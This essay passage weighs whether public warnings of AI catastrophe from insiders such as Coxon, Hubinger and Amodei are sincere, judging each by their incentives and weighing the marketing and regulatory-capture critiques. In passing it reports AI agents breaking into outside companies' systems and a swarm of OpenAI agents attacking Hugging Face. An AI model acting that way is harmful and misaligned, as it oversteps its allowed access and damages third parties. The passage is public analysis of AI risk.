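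If ties to an employer discourage staff from speaking out, we would expect Coxon to have stayed silent, or at least to have waited for his shares. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees receive their first shares after six, as Mills reports in *Scoop* (2026). By that account, he gave up shares in a company about to go public when he could have received them by working two more months. Some critics said he had joined later and stayed only about six weeks. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, calls these claims lies and suspects they came from an inaccurate AI-generated profile.

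Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain by inflating Anthropic's valuation, but he still owned shares in OpenAI. His warning could have raised their value if talk of extinction attracts investors, as many critics believe, or lowered it if such talk frightens them. However, his posts also called OpenAI irresponsible and raised the idea of banning its main activity, which seems unlikely to help its share price. The equity he gave up is clearer evidence, because he lost it regardless of how talk of extinction affects investors.

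Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. According to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the first post had 169 million views by 13 September. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI over safety in 2024 had reached about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million.

Those earlier figures better indicate what Coxon could have expected, so fame on this scale probably wasn't his motive. He did want to be heard. The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, and paddo attributes the timing to an ordinary press embargo. A sincere person with a warning wants an audience as much as a fame-seeker does, so the planning is weak evidence of either motive.

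His incentives changed once the posts spread. Within five days he had appeared on CNN and on ABC's Sunday politics programme. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) describes him as a former safety researcher, although he had worked on making models more capable. His public standing now rests on the warning, so his later statements are weaker evidence of sincerity than the original posts.

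Coxon wrote in the thread that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives tone this down for the press. If he is right, misreporting at AI companies lowers public estimates. He did not give a p(doom) of his own. Marcus considers Coxon well placed to describe what colleagues think, but sees no reason to trust him or them on how a machine could actually exterminate humanity.

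### Hubinger and Amodei respond

Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% in a reply to Coxon, 83 minutes after the post about colleagues' beliefs. He wrote that Coxon was correct. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making it do what people want) and was not clearly on track to find one.

The company's head of alignment science said all this while still employed there, contrary to what a simple model of employer influence would predict. But a statement can go against a company's interest without hurting the employee who makes it. Many of his colleagues seem to share his fears, so he may have lost no standing among them, and his chief executive soon agreed with Coxon in public. His work also matters more if the danger is great. His admission that there was no plan is stronger evidence of sincerity than the 10%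 estimate, because it reflects badly on the work he leads.

According to paddo, two more Anthropic researchers then called Coxon's account broadly accurate, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said extreme caution was now needed. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings from nine experts, including staff at Google DeepMind.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people who have been hiding an opinion admit it once they see that others share it. It resembles career herding in reverse, since the first person to speak makes speaking safer for everyone else. A bandwagon would look much the same from outside, because people also join in when an opinion becomes popular. Their earlier statements help to tell the two apart. Hubinger was the lead author of a 2019 paper on how trained AI systems might come to pursue goals of their own, so he didn't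 get his worry from a viral post.

Amodei's public agreement with Coxon is weak evidence of what Amodei believed beforehand. In January 2026 he had urged people to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay on slowing down, and on 13 September he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. By then employees had confirmed Coxon's account in front of tens of millions of people, so denying it would have been awkward.

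Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% to 25% on a podcast in October 2023 and at 25% at an Axios event in September 2025. Between the spring of 2023 and that event, investors' valuation of Anthropic rose from about $4 billion to $183 billion. His estimate didn't fall, though the rising value of his stake may have given him a reason to reassure people. He may have been sincere, but he may also have believed that alarm is good for business or wanted to look consistent.

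Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, whether or not competitors did the same. This promise runs against his interests, since the evaluators may find something embarrassing. His larger proposal, for companies to slow down together, would conflict less with his interests. He writes that it would let developers do safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

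Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that AI development carries a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and that the right choices can make it very small. This is consistent with the 25% estimate if he doubts that they will make those choices. Holding both positions is also convenient for a company that wants to warn the public and keep building, because listeners can focus on either the warning or the reassurance.

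### Whether warnings sell AI

Many critics think warnings of AI catastrophe serve the industry. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that when insiders say their products could end humanity, they mean that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, likewise says the warnings advertise the technology's extraordinary power. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story the industry has imposed on the public.

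Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, agrees with Shendruk that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, and argues that it does so whether or not the executives believe it. She finds the timing suspicious, because Altman, Amodei and Musk called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Marcus thinks that some of the companies believe their warnings, but that a decade of such talk has made them richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time.

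The marketing theory fits statements about how powerful AI is much better than statements about how careless its makers are. No company gains when a departing employee calls it irresponsible. The theory also fits the earlier cases poorly. If warnings about AI helped to sell it, Hinton would have had less reason to consider Google's interests before giving one. Investors' reactions offer little support either. Lennard herself notes that AI shares fell in the days after the September warnings, though share prices fall for many reasons and a few days of prices are weak evidence. Investment in AI has grown along with its abilities and revenue, so Marcus's correlation doesn't show that fear attracted the money.

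Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested part of Lennard's argument by showing about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain different kinds of news about AI. Those who read about existential risk became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against the idea that fear of extinction crowds out readers' other concerns. The study doesn't show whether existential risk leaves legislators and journalists, whose time is limited, with less time for other harms.

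A related charge is regulatory capture, in which a company seeks rules that suit it and burden its competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The following month, LeCun said the company was scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic had backed SB 53, which exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from most of its requirements.

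That answers the complaint about start-ups better than the complaint about large rivals. Amodei's November essay proposes legal limits on how fast companies may let AI improve itself, and a company near the front could gain from a rule that slows those behind it. But the rule would also bind the leader, and Amodei had been working on AI risk since 2016, years before he had a company to protect. If the September warnings were meant to win favourable rules, they were poorly received at first. PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected calls for greater oversight. The White House later advocated steps similar to Amodei's in an accord on superintelligence.

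### The same test for low numbers

Experts who profit from playing down the risk deserve as much suspicion as those who profit from raising alarm. Jensen Huang's dismissal of the 10% figure protects his chip sales, so it is weak evidence of how likely he thinks catastrophe is. The same goes for officials who have staked their policy on rapid AI growth, and for LeCun, whose opinion of language models is also the case for his company. All of them may be sincere, but as with Vera's warning to her clients, we would expect them to say these things whether or not they believed them.

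Reassurance is most telling when it comes from people with a reason to sound alarmed. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who study how to understand and steer AI models, argued in a 2023 essay that an AI takeover was only about 1% likely. Researchers in their field get funding and attention more easily when people are frightened, so the low estimate ran somewhat against their interest. Marcus is also a partial example. He wants tighter control of AI companies, and a real threat of extinction would strengthen his case, yet he calls the scenario absurd. But he has built his reputation on doubting the abilities of language models, and a low estimate is consistent with that doubt.

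By this standard, Kokotajlo and Coxon have given better evidence of sincerity than Huang, because they gave up something, or expected to, and he did not. Their sincerity doesn't show that the risk is closer to Kokotajlo's 70% than to zero. An engineer who resigns shows that he is frightened, but he may be frightened by an argument that Huang has heard and found unconvincing, so listeners still have to judge the argument.

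### People nobody hears from

These cases are few, and they are known because the people involved spoke in public, so they are a poor sample of AI company staff. Suppose 1% of a company's 5,000 employees think a catastrophe is likely, and one of those 50 resigns with a viral post. The public would see the same resignation if half the staff agreed with him. Supportive replies from colleagues are some evidence of wider agreement, but even nine of them could come from a small minority.

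In most of the cases, the speaker's incentives changed around the same time as major news about AI. Hinton left Google within two months of the release of GPT-4, a model that startled many researchers, and Coxon resigned in the weeks after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems. Either man might have become more alarmed even if he had stayed in his job.

None of these cases involves someone who left a group that campaigns on AI risk for an unrelated job and then found that she had been overstating her fears. Her story would be as informative as Hinton's, but she would have little reason to announce it, and a post saying that she now felt somewhat calmer would be unlikely to spread widely.
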